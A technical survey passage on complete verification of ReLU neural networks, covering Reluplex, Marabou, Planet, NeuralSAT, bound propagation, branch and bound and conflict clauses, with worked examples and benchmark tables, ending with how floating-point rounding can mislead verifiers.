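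When the loop reaches the limit of five, the solver splits on the second neuron. If that neuron is inactive, yB equals h1 and cannot reach 1. If it is active, the solver must also split on the first neuron, and it refutes both resulting cases. The region is therefore proved robust with two splits and three refutations.

### Soundness, completeness and termination

Katz and colleagues prove three properties of the method, all of which assume exact arithmetic.

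Soundness means that the solver's answers are correct. If it returns "satisfiable", its values meet every constraint of the original query. If every case ends in failure, the query has no solution. The proof of the second part shows that any solution would survive in some case. Pivots and updates do not change which assignments satisfy the equations, and a split keeps every solution in at least one of its two cases, since s is either at least 0 or at most 0. The failure rule cannot apply to a case that contains a solution, so if the query had one, not every case could end in failure.

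Katz and colleagues define completeness to mean that for every query, some sequence of rules leads to an answer. One such sequence splits on every neuron first and then runs simplex on each resulting linear program. This enumeration is slow, and Reluplex tries to avoid it, but its existence proves that the rules are complete.

The solver may never choose a sequence of steps that leads to an answer, even when one exists, as in the loop above. To guarantee termination, it needs a simplex strategy that cannot cycle, such as Bland's rule, a standard choice, and a fixed limit on the repairs of each pair. Each neuron can then be repaired only finitely many times before a split fixes its state. Together, the three properties make Reluplex a complete verifier in theory. The program uses floating-point numbers, so the proofs do not cover its rounding errors.

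### The 2017 experiments

In the comparison with general solvers described earlier, only Reluplex solved all eight queries. MathSAT solved two, one in 34 minutes and the other in 2 hours 43 minutes. Gurobi's logs show that it quickly solved the queries that needed no case splits and timed out whenever it had to split. Because every query was satisfiable, the test did not show how the solvers compare at proving queries unsatisfiable.

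The larger experiments did include proofs and used 45 networks from the ACAS Xu prototype. Together, the networks took up less than 3 MB and were a possible replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Each network covers one of five previous advisories and one of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right.

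Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Each query described a violation, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds:

| Property | Result (networks) | Total time | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | unsatisfiable (41), timeout (4) | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | unsatisfiable (1) | 8 minutes | 88,388 |
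| | satisfiable (35) | 23 hours | 284,515 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | unsatisfiable (42) | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | unsatisfiable (42) | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | unsatisfiable (1) | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | unsatisfiable (1) | 50 hours | 548,496 |
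| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timeout (1) | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | satisfiable (1) | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | unsatisfiable (1) | 28 hours | 227,002 |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a narrower range than in property 6: "clear of conflict" | unsatisfiable (1) | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

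Of the 171 queries, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. The solver made far fewer splits than the 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns of each network. The deepest chain of nested splits for a single-network property was 69, so the solver did not split on more than three quarters of the 300 neurons along that path. Katz and colleagues found that once the solver had split on about 10% of the neurons, tighter bounds often determined the states of all the others.

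All 45 networks are the same size, yet the average proof took about five minutes for property 4 and more than two and a half hours for property 1. The input region probably explains much of the difference. Property 4 fixes one angle and confines the distance and speeds to narrow ranges, while property 1 leaves both angles free. Property 7, which timed out, covers the full range of every input.

The robustness queries show the effect of the region more directly, because only δ changes along each row. They used one network and five arbitrarily chosen reference inputs. Times are in seconds, and Katz and colleagues list them as follows:

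| Input | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsat, 57 | unsat, 609 | sat, 24 | sat, 239 | sat, 135 |
| 2 | unsat, 5 | unsat, 57 | unsat, 285 | unsat, 1,167 | unsat, 5,880 |
| 3 | unsat, 1 | unsat, 53 | unsat, 99 | unsat, 436 | unsat, 863 |
| 4 | unsat, 7 | unsat, 656 | sat, 1,168 | sat, 977 | sat, 2 |
| 5 | unsat, 6 | unsat, 221 | unsat, 1,331 | unsat, 4,344 | unsat, 14,560 |

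The proofs took longer at every input as δ grew. For input 5, a region ten times as wide took about 2,400 times as long. This fits the fact that a proof must cover every linear piece the region touches, and a larger region usually touches more of them.

The satisfiable queries follow no such pattern. The time to find a counterexample depends heavily on where the search goes first. For input 4, Reluplex found one in 2 seconds at δ = 0.1 but needed almost 20 minutes at δ = 0.05, where adversarial points are presumably rarer. For input 1, the smallest satisfiable box was the quickest, at 24 seconds. The point found there also lies in the two larger boxes, but Reluplex solved each query from scratch and took 239 seconds on one of the larger boxes.

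### Marabou and the sum of infeasibilities

Reluplex's successor, Marabou, began as a from-scratch reimplementation of the Reluplex procedure. By version 2.0, a method called DeepSoI had replaced that procedure as the default (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). DeepSoI addresses the main weakness of Reluplex's repairs, that each one corrects a single pair without regard to the rest. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, by Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, introduced DeepSoI with a measure of how far all the pairs together are from agreeing.

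The search works within a relaxation that always keeps h ≥ 0 and h ≥ s and also limits how far h can rise above its true value. The error of one neuron is

min(h − s, h).

The first term is zero when the neuron behaves as an active neuron should, and the second is zero when it behaves as an inactive one should. The sum of infeasibilities adds these errors over all neurons. It is never negative and is zero exactly when every ReLU constraint holds, so a point where the sum is zero is a real counterexample.

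The minimum in the formula makes the sum hard to minimize directly. DeepSoI therefore picks one of the two terms for each neuron, which amounts to choosing an activation pattern. The sum is then linear, and a linear program finds its smallest value within the relaxation. If that value is zero, the search ends. Otherwise, DeepSoI picks a neuron at random, switches its term and solves the new linear program.

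In the example network with δ = 0.6, suppose the search starts with both neurons inactive. The cost is h1 + h2, which cannot fall below 1 because the query requires yB ≥ 1. Switching the first neuron to active changes the cost to (h1 − s1) + h2. The new cost is zero at (0.6, 0.6), where s1 = h1 = 1.2 and s2 = h2 = 0, so a single switch leads to a counterexample.

With δ = 0.4, the smallest cost is 1 when both neurons are inactive and 0.2 for each of the other three patterns, so it never reaches zero. The 0.2 is the amount by which B's best possible score, 0.8, falls short of A's.

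DeepSoI always accepts a switch that lowers the cost. It sometimes accepts one that raises the cost, which helps it avoid getting stuck at a pattern where any one switch would do so. In the experiments, the probability of accepting an increase of c was e^(−10c), or about 37% for an increase of 0.1 and less than 1% for an increase of 0.5. After two rejected switches, the search stopped and the solver made a case split. It preferred to split on the neuron whose switches had changed the cost most, a rule called pseudo-impact.

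DeepSoI could in principle prove a query unsatisfiable by trying every pattern, but Wu and colleagues call this impractical. The proofs still come from case splits. They tested the method inside Marabou on 990 queries about image classifiers and networks that steer a taxiing aircraft, with a limit of one hour each:

| Method | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| Marabou's case splits with a linear relaxation only | 463 |
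| The same, with DeepSoI | 711 |
| DeepSoI with pseudo-impact splits | 730 |
| Gurobi, with binary variables | 673 |

The first two rows use the same starting bounds and the same rule for choosing splits, so the gain of 248 queries comes mainly from DeepSoI. Gurobi was still ahead on some groups, including the smallest MNIST network, where it solved 77 of 90 queries and the best DeepSoI version solved 70.

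A further test suggests that longer local searches mostly help to find counterexamples. On 360 queries, Wu and colleagues raised the number of rejected switches before a split from one to six. The solver then solved 207 satisfiable queries instead of 192, and 89 unsatisfiable ones instead of 91. They also used the solver to improve on AutoAttack, a strong attack program. For 120 MNIST queries, they started at the distance of the attack's adversarial point and repeatedly reduced it by 2%. The solver found a closer adversarial point in 53% of cases, and these points were 26% closer on average.

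Marabou 2.0 also reduced the computation needed for case splits. For each ReLU, it adds a variable a = h − s with a ≥ 0 at the start. The solver can then fix the neuron as active by setting the upper bound of a to 0, or as inactive by setting the upper bound of h to 0. Neither step adds an equation, so the solver need not rebuild the tableau. In the developers' measurements, this more than halved the running time of the simplex engine. On 745 queries from four applications, version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263. Marabou came second in the 2023 verification competition, with the highest score of any tool that did not use a graphics processor.

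### Marabou in 2025 and 2026

Marabou can settle queries on very small networks. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, a 2025 paper on a classifier for a space application, used it on networks with one layer of ten ReLU neurons, and every query ended in a proof or a counterexample. This is unsurprising, since ten neurons allow few activation patterns.

Much of the recent work on larger networks returns to the split between Boolean and theory solving used in general SMT solvers. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) connects Marabou to CaDiCaL, a modern Boolean satisfiability solver. CaDiCaL proposes neuron states, and Marabou checks them as the theory solver. Unlike the solvers that failed in 2017, Marabou can reason about a ReLU before its state is fixed. The combination also turns refutations into conflict clauses and writes proofs that a separate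 program can check.

Two projects from 2026 try to choose splits better or avoid them. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, simulate several candidate splits before committing to one. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, use similar trial runs to learn which neuron states force others. They compared Marabou with and without this addition, using PICID's conflict clauses in both versions and a limit of 20 minutes per query:

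| Benchmark | Version | Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | without | 99 | 24 | 40 |
| ACAS Xu | with | 124 | 24 | 15 |
| MNIST | without | 102 | 27 | 122 |
| MNIST | with | 137 | 29 | 85 |
| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | without | 242 | 596 | 238 |
| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | with | 266 | 575 | 235 |

The extra information led to more proofs on all three benchmarks but did little to help find counterexamples. On SafeNLP, Marabou found 21 fewer. Davis and Wu attribute this drop to chance, saying that the extra information slightly changes the search order, which can delay reaching the case that contains a counterexample.

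On ACAS Xu, the solved unsatisfiable queries took 76 seconds on average with the addition and 142 without it. Many proofs on these networks took hours in 2017. The comparison with 2017 is rough, because the machines and the mix of queries differ and the newer averages leave out timeouts. Fifteen of the 163 ACAS Xu queries still timed out, even though the networks have only 300 ReLU neurons.

Marabou can now also avoid some of the repeated work seen in the 2017 robustness table. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) searched for the largest robust δ around each of 1,000 MNIST images, which takes a series of queries per image. If a combination of neuron states is impossible in a large box, it is also impossible in every smaller box inside it. Marabou therefore saved the impossible combinations it found and reused them whenever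 δ became smaller. This cut the average time per image from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of images it finished from 160 to 185. The other 815 timed out before the search had located the largest robust δ to within 0.001.

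## Ruling out many linear pieces at once

A solver can exclude a group of linear pieces with a single bound. In the example network, the label stays A wherever the solver can prove that yB is below 1. Solvers usually try a bound that is quick to compute, then a tighter one if the first fails, and split the query only if neither is enough.

### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation finds a range of values for each neuron, one layer at a time. For a weighted sum s = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b whose inputs have known limits, the upper bound u uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. The lower bound l uses the opposite limits. The ReLU then maps the range [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)], which the next layer takes as its input range.

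These ranges fix the state of some neurons. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active throughout the region, and if u ≤ 0, it is inactive. Only neurons with l < 0 < u are unstable. Around the reference input (2, 1) with δ = 0.4, s1 lies between 2.2 and 3.8 and s2 between 0.2 and 1.8. Both neurons are therefore active everywhere in the box, and the solver never has to split. Around (0, 0), both are unstable however small δ is.

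As shown earlier, intervals prove the example robust at δ = 0.2. At δ = 0.3, however, they give yB ≤ 1.2, although the true maximum is 0.6. The calculation allows both neurons to output 0.6 at the same input, but the first does so only at x2 = 0.3 and the second only at x2 = −0.3. Intervals don't record this dependence between the neurons, and the resulting error tends to grow from layer to layer.

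### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps the link between each neuron's sum and its output. For an unstable neuron, it replaces h = max(0, s) with three linear constraints:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ s

h ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of h against s, the ReLU is flat from s = l to s = 0 and then rises to the point (u, u). The third constraint keeps h on or below the straight line between the two ends. Together, the three constraints enclose a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU between l and u. Ehlers made this relaxation the basis of Planet. The mixed-integer encoding gives the same relaxation when the binary variable d may take any value between 0 and 1.

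Since every constraint is now linear, one linear program covers all the pieces, though a solution to it may be a spurious counterexample.

In the example network, l = −2δ and u = 2δ for both neurons, so the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0.5·s + δ. Adding it up for the two neurons gives

yB = h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5·(s1 + s2) + 2δ = x1 + 2δ ≤ 3δ.

The variable x2 cancels out, which is the link that intervals lose. The bounds compare as follows:

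| δ | Intervals (4δ) | Triangle (3δ) | True maximum (2δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The triangle therefore proves robustness at 0.3, where intervals fail, but not at 0.4. Bunel and colleagues point out that Reluplex used a looser relaxation, with h ≤ u instead of the sloping line. In the example, this gives 4δ, which is no better than intervals.

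The triangle depends on l and u, so better bounds make it smaller. Planet obtains them by solving two linear programs per neuron, one that minimises its value and one that maximises it. It includes the query's label condition in these programs, so the new bounds describe only inputs that could still be counterexamples. At δ = 0.4, this is enough to settle the example without a split. The relaxation allows yB ≥ 1 only if x1 + 0.8 ≥ 1, so x1 is at least 0.2 and both sums are at least −0.2. With l = −0.2 and u = 0.8, the line becomes h ≤ 0.8·s + 0.16, and

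yB ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.32 ≤ 0.96.

At δ = 0.45, a second round of tightening is necessary. Each round adds computation because it requires two linear programs for every neuron. Planet stops tightening when a round changes the bounds very little, or after 5,000 updates on very large networks.

### Bound propagation

Linear programs become slow to solve on large networks, and Bunel and colleagues identify them as a bottleneck. Bound propagation avoids them by keeping just one line above each unstable ReLU and one below it. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line gives the bound h ≥ α·s, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

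The method starts from the quantity to be bounded and works backward. It replaces each ReLU output with one of its lines and each sum with its formula, until only the inputs remain. Take A's lead over B, m = 1 − h1 − h2. Both outputs reduce the lead, so a lower bound on m uses their upper lines:

m ≥ 1 − (0.5·s1 + δ) − (0.5·s2 + δ) = 1 − x1 − 2δ ≥ 1 − 3δ.

This matches the linear program. In deeper networks the result is usually looser, because the triangle has two lower edges and bound propagation uses only one lower line. The slope α of that line can greatly affect the bound. If B's score were h1 − h2, its upper bound would use the lower line for h2. Setting α = 0 would give 2δ, the true maximum, while α = 1 would give 3δ. The verifier α-β-CROWN adjusts these slopes to tighten the final bound.

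The calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can process a whole layer at once and many subproblems in parallel. The version that Bunel and colleagues use takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are inconclusive, the solver splits the query into smaller ones and bounds each separately. This is branch and bound. At δ = 0.4, using the triangle with the original interval bounds, it proceeds like this:

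| Case | Upper bound on yB | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No neuron fixed | 1.2 | split on the first neuron |
| First inactive | 0.8 | refuted |
| First active | 1.2 | split on the second neuron |
| First active, second active | 0.8 | refuted |
| First active, second inactive | 0.8 | refuted |

The inactive side closes immediately, as before. On the active side, the triangle still allows h2 = 0.4 at the input (0.4, 0.4), where its actual value is 0, so the solver has to split again.

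Bunel and colleagues describe the general method as a search for the smallest value of m. The solver discards any case whose lower bound on m is positive. Every real input it tries gives an upper bound, and an input with m ≤ 0 is a counterexample. In the example, the input (0.4, 0) gives m = 0.2, and the three refuted cases show that this is the exact minimum. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex and Planet are both special cases of this method that differ in their bounds and in how they choose splits.

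A solver can also split the input region. Suppose it halves the range of x1, then halves the right half again. The triangle bounds on the three resulting boxes are about 0.53, 0.72 and 0.96, so this also proves robustness with three cases. Input splits tighten the bounds in every layer, and they work well for ACAS Xu, which has 5 inputs. But on an image with 784 pixels, one split narrows the range of a single pixel, which may hardly affect the scores. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting inadequate for large networks and developed a rule for splitting on neurons.

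### Conflict clauses

Plain branch and bound uses a refutation once and then discards it, while a solver with clause learning records it as a conflict clause. For example, if the solver refutes a case with neurons 1, 2 and 5 active, it records that these three cannot all be active in a counterexample and never tries that combination again.

A clause that names k neurons out of n excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ activation patterns, so removing one neuron from the clause doubles that number. A solver that records every state it had fixed learns long clauses that exclude relatively few patterns. Suppose the example network had a third neuron, max(0, x2), with weight zero in both scores. At δ = 0.4, the solver fixes the third neuron as inactive, then the first, and reaches a contradiction. The recorded clause excludes only patterns in which both neurons are inactive, so the solver would later have to refute the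 inactive first neuron again with the third active.

Planet shortens clauses with elastic filtering. It lets the solution violate each fixed state by some amount, called slack, and solves a linear program to find the smallest total slack that removes the contradiction. Here the first neuron needs a slack of 0.2, because h2 can supply only 0.8 of the required score, and the third needs none. Planet then forbids slack for the neuron that needed the most and solves the program again, repeating until there is no solution. In this example, that takes one step, so the clause contains only the condition that the first neuron is active.

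Elastic filtering requires solving several linear programs for each clause. Isac and colleagues instead derive the clause from the solver's existing refutation. Bounds that the refutation does not use are irrelevant. Their tool, PICID, traces each remaining bound back to the query, an earlier deduction or a state that the solver had fixed, and puts only the fixed states in the clause. In the example, the refutation adds h1 ≤ 0 and h2 ≤ 0.8. Only the first bound depends on a fixed state, so the clause again includes only the first neuron.

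Clauses also let a solver undo several decisions at once, which is known as backjumping. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with five neurons. The solver already knows that:

- if neuron 1 is active, so is neuron 2;
- if neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active;
- if neuron 2 is active, so is neuron 4;
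- neurons 3 and 4 cannot both be active.

The solver fixes neuron 5 as inactive in its third decision and neuron 1 as active in its sixth. The rules then force neurons 2, 3 and 4 to be active, which contradicts the last rule. Tracing each forced state back to its cause shows that only these two decisions led to the conflict, so the solver learns that neuron 1 cannot be active while neuron 5 is inactive. It returns directly to the third decision, drops the unrelated fourth and fifth, and sets neuron 1 to inactive without guessing.

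### Planet on handwritten digits

Planet combines these methods around a Boolean satisfiability solver. After each decision, it first recalculates the neurons' ranges, which takes a single pass through the network and often fixes more neurons. For example, if the first neuron is inactive, the second-layer neuron used earlier, h3 = max(0, h1 − h2 − 0.1), must be inactive too. Planet solves a linear program only when such steps yield nothing more.

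A linear program can be useful even when it has a solution. Planet uses it to find the smallest possible total output of the neurons not yet fixed. In the original example at δ = 0.4, this minimum is 1, because h1 + h2 must be at least 1. The two neurons therefore cannot both be inactive, and Planet can record this as a clause.

The digit test described earlier used a network with 18 ReLU neurons and 48 pooling nodes. Each pooling node passes on the largest of 16 inputs, so it has 16 possible states. Ehlers gives the number of combinations of node states as 2¹⁶², although the product in the paper, 16⁴⁸ · 2⁸ · 2¹⁰, equals 2²¹⁰. Either way, there are far too many combinations to enumerate. Planet still completed its proof for the 8% region in 1 minute 47 seconds.

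The solver timed out on the 12% query, and its output showed that it was learning long conflict clauses. A wider region loosens the bounds and leaves more nodes undecided. The solver then probably has to fix more of them before it reaches a contradiction, and each contradiction rules out fewer linear pieces.

Another test suggests that queries near the boundary between satisfiable and unsatisfiable are the hardest. Ehlers looked for an image that the network would score as a 2 with a given lead over every other digit. Planet found one with a lead of 20 in 4 minutes 25 seconds and one with a lead of 30 in about 33 minutes. It proved in under five minutes that no image had a lead of 50, but at 35 it timed out after four hours.

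### NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT uses bound propagation as well as linear programs inside the DPLL(T) design. On the example at δ = 0.4, its search could run as follows:

1. With no neuron fixed, the bound on yB is 1.2, so it guesses that the first neuron is inactive.
2. The bound falls to 0.8, a conflict. It learns that the first neuron must be active and undoes the guess.
3. The new clause fixes the first neuron as active. The bound is 1.2 again, so it guesses that the second neuron is inactive.
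4. The bound is 0.8, so it learns that the second neuron must be active too.
5. With both neurons active, the bound is still 0.8. No guess is left to undo, so the query is unsatisfiable.

NeuralSAT also restarts its search after 300 cases or 50 seconds. It drops all its decisions but keeps its clauses, then tries the neurons in another order, so a bad early split does not slow the whole search. Duong and colleagues tested restarts on 60 hard queries about networks with 9,000 to 49,000 neurons that classify small colour photographs. With up to three restarts, NeuralSAT proved 58 of the queries within 30 minutes each, compared with 38 without restarts.

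Both versions learned clauses, so the 53% gain measures the effect of restarts, not of clause learning. Clause learning was not essential for these queries, since α-β-CROWN solved all 60 and did not learn clauses at the time.

Duong and colleagues also report that, in a network with 62,464 neurons, the average clause involved 16 of them and could therefore exclude 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ activation patterns. This is only one in every 65,536 patterns, and many of the excluded patterns could not have occurred anyway.

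NeuralSAT was less impressive on small networks. On a group of MNIST queries it proved 34, while an older version of Marabou, which learned no clauses, proved 35. Duong and colleagues suggest that clause learning helps mainly in long searches on large networks.

*NeuralSAT*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, describes a parallel search since added to the tool. The search explores both sides of a split at once, and its processes share the clauses they learn. The theory solver also uses small mixed-integer programs to test whether a neuron is unstable, because a neuron with a fixed state never needs a split. For networks with small fully connected layers, the newest version first tries to solve the whole query as a mixed-integer program. This raised the number of proofs on a set of text classifiers from 378 to 411, so a direct approach can do better than a search with learned clauses on small networks.

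### Reusing conflicts in later queries

A conflict clause is a statement about one query and may be false for another. Elsaleh and colleagues prove that a second query can safely reuse it under three conditions:

- both queries concern the same network;
- the second input region lies inside the first;
- every output that would satisfy the second query would also satisfy the first.

Any counterexample to the second query would also be a counterexample to the first, so if a combination of states contains no counterexample to the first query, it contains none to the second.

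In the example network, at δ = 0.4, the solver learns a clause that rules out counterexamples with both neurons active. At δ = 0.6, the counterexample (0.6, 0) has this pattern, so a solver that kept the old clause would miss it and could report a vulnerable region as robust. A clause learned at δ = 0.6, such as the one that rules out both neurons being inactive, remains valid at 0.4.

A binary search for the largest robust δ moves both up and down, so each query can inherit clauses only from earlier queries with a larger δ. This limits the benefit, and the speedup in the MNIST experiment described earlier was 1.35 times. Marabou recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but these excluded a case or fixed a neuron only about eight times.

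Input splitting suits the method better, because every new box lies inside the one it came from. Elsaleh and colleagues tested it on 491 queries about a network used to certify a spacecraft docking controller. Whenever Marabou timed out on a box, it split the box in two and reused the box's clauses on both halves. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speedup of 1.92 times.

Reusing conflicts helped little in explaining traffic-sign classifications, where the task was to find a small set of pixels that fixes the label whatever the other pixels are. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that later queries could use, and for those 70, reuse reduced the average set from 849 to 844 pixels. Recording conflicts could slow Marabou down at first, but it later reached small sets somewhat sooner than it did without reuse.

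### Choosing the neuron to split

In branch and bound, a poor early split can double the work below it, so solvers rank the unstable neurons before choosing one. Several rules are in common use:

- Polarity prefers a neuron whose lower and upper bounds are about equally far from zero.
- BaBSR, the rule of Bunel and colleagues, makes a quick estimate of how much each split would improve the bound on the output.
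- Filtered Smart Branching takes the best candidates from BaBSR, simulates each split and recalculates the bounds.
- Pseudo-impact is the rule from Marabou's DeepSoI method, described earlier.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* extends the simulation to two levels of splits. In Marabou, it rates a split by how many further neurons become fixed on each side. If a neurons become fixed on one side and b on the other, the score is

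a·b / (a + b + 1).

The formula favours balanced splits. Fixing five neurons on each side scores about 2.3, while nine on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8, since the second side remains almost as hard as before. The simulations are expensive, so Marabou uses them only for the top five levels of the search, where a bad choice costs most. These are the numbers of queries solved within 30 minutes each:

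| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP (regions defined by neuron states) | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys (networks in computer systems) | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, 20 layers of 20 neurons | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
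| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

The largest gain is 57%, on NAP with BaBSR. On the three wider MNIST networks, lookahead makes almost no difference. It slows down easy queries but can speed up hard ones. One easy query went from 0.2 seconds to 2.5 with lookahead, and one hard query went from 538 seconds to 66. α-β-CROWN already simulated one level of splits, and adding a second level solved only two more queries, though it cut the average time on the harder proofs by roughly 15 to 24%.

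The table also shows that neither basic rule is always better. BaBSR solves far more queries on the narrow, deep MNIST network, and pseudo-impact solves more on the network with two wide layers.

Swisa and Katz therefore trained a program to choose each split using the neurons' current bounds, the scores from existing rules and the progress of the search. The program first learns to imitate the existing rules, then improves by trial and error. The penalty for a split is the number of splits that follow it, divided by the largest number possible.

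They tested it on about 3,000 robustness queries for one ACAS Xu network, with a limit of one hour each:

| Rule | Counterexamples | Proofs | Timeouts | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 253 | 2,595 | 122 | 328 |
| Polarity | 252 | 2,574 | 144 | 349 |
| BaBSR | 244 | 2,550 | 176 | 377 |
| Pseudo-impact | 88 | 2,319 | 563 | 750 |

The learned rule cut the average time by 56% compared with pseudo-impact, but by only 6% compared with polarity, which needs no training. It solved 22 more queries than polarity, mostly hard ones. Training took about two hours and used about 5% of the queries, so it makes sense only for someone with many queries about the same network. Swisa and Katz tested the method only on ACAS Xu networks and trained a separate program for each of their two sets of queries, so it is unclear how well a learned rule would transfer to other networks.

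### Lookahead lemmas

Davis and Wu simulate splits to get information that the solver can keep even if it never makes those splits. Before the search starts, the solver fixes each unstable neuron as active, then as inactive, and calculates bounds for both cases. If one state is impossible, the neuron must have the other. If one state forces another neuron's state, the solver records an implication. With the second-layer neuron h3 from above, it would record that if the first neuron is inactive, the third is too, and therefore that if the third is active, so is the first.

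For the original example network at δ = 0.4, these trials show that yB is at most 0.8 if either neuron is inactive. Any counterexample must therefore have both neurons active, and a final bound of 0.8 for that case completes the proof without any search.

The implications also shorten conflict clauses. If a clause rules out a combination of six neuron states, and the implications show that two of those states contradict each other, the solver can replace the clause with one containing only those two. When a short clause fixes another neuron's state for the whole query, the solver can repeat the trials with tighter bounds.

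The trials sometimes took a significant share of the running time, such as 19% on MNIST in the Marabou experiments described earlier. In α-β-CROWN, which by then had its own form of conflict clauses, the method added between one and four proofs on each of four image benchmarks. On one of them, the average number of cases fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average time for a proof fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds. A graphics processor can bound many cases at once, so avoiding a case saves much less time than it would in a solver that works through them one by one.

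## What an unsatisfiable answer guarantees about the running network

When a solver answers "unsatisfiable", a developer would like to conclude that the deployed program gives every input in the region the same label. That conclusion combines three separate claims:

1. The formula has no solution over the real numbers.
2. The solver's own computation was correct.
3. The deployed program, which rounds its numbers, has no adversarial point in the region.

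An unsatisfiable answer can be correct even if the solver made an arithmetic error in its proof. A correct proof about real numbers, however, may not hold for a program that rounds. In the example network with δ = 0.496, yB is at most 0.992 over the real numbers, so the solver is right to report that the query is unsatisfiable. Now suppose the program rounds every sum to two decimal places. At the input (0.496, 0), both weighted sums become 0.50 and yB becomes 1.00. B then ties with A, which the query counts as a change of label.

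Real programs keep about 7 or 16 significant digits, so their errors are usually far smaller.

### Rounding inside the solver

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a calculation can depend on the order of its operations. In double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, evaluating 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ from left to right gives 0, because 10²⁰ + 2020 is rounded to 10²⁰. Subtracting first gives 2020.

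A solver can avoid rounding by calculating with exact fractions, but Katz and colleagues estimate that this is at least ten times slower, and a query on a large network can take millions of pivots. Reluplex therefore used double precision with a safeguard. After every 5,000 pivots, it recalculated the basic variables from the original equations and added up the differences from their current values. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt the tableau from the original one with a much shorter series of pivots, which accumulates less error. Most experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer. Rebuilding the tableau does not undo a refutation that rested on faulty numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguard increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness.

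Planet also used double precision. In most steps of the search, it accepted one value as no greater than another only if the first was smaller by at least a fixed margin of 0.0001. Ehlers considered this sufficient because the trained networks' weights were not extreme, and saw no disagreement with Yices, which calculates exactly. That is reasonable evidence for those networks, but other weights can produce larger errors.

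Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, chose a network's weights so that rounding errors could mislead MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns a query into a mixed-integer program. At some inputs, one neuron adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The exact sum is 1, but ω + 1 rounds to ω in double precision, so adding the 1 before subtracting ω gives 0. The deployed program adds the 1 last and gets the right result. The order of addition inside a commercial solver is hard to control, and a solver that loses the 1 treats the neuron as inactive everywhere and finds only one label.

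Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 combinations of weights with three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. Every network had adversarial points, yet all three solvers reported every query as unsatisfiable. A weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 extra layers. With 50, the weights average about 2.1. All three solvers still wrongly reported unsatisfiability for at least 92% of these networks with ω = 2⁵⁴ and for all those with a larger ω.

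They then hid such a switch in an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to the digit it would otherwise output. This pixel is black in every MNIST image, so with δ = 0.1 every test image has an adversarial point. MIPVerify should have reported adversarial points or misclassification for 100% of the images, but it reported them for 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

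To defend against the attack, Zombori and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This did not affect accuracy, but ω and −ω no longer cancelled exactly. In about half of the trials, the change disabled the switch. In one network where the switch still worked, MIPVerify now found adversarial points for 98.3% of the test images. The defence takes little computation, but it addresses only this attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible.

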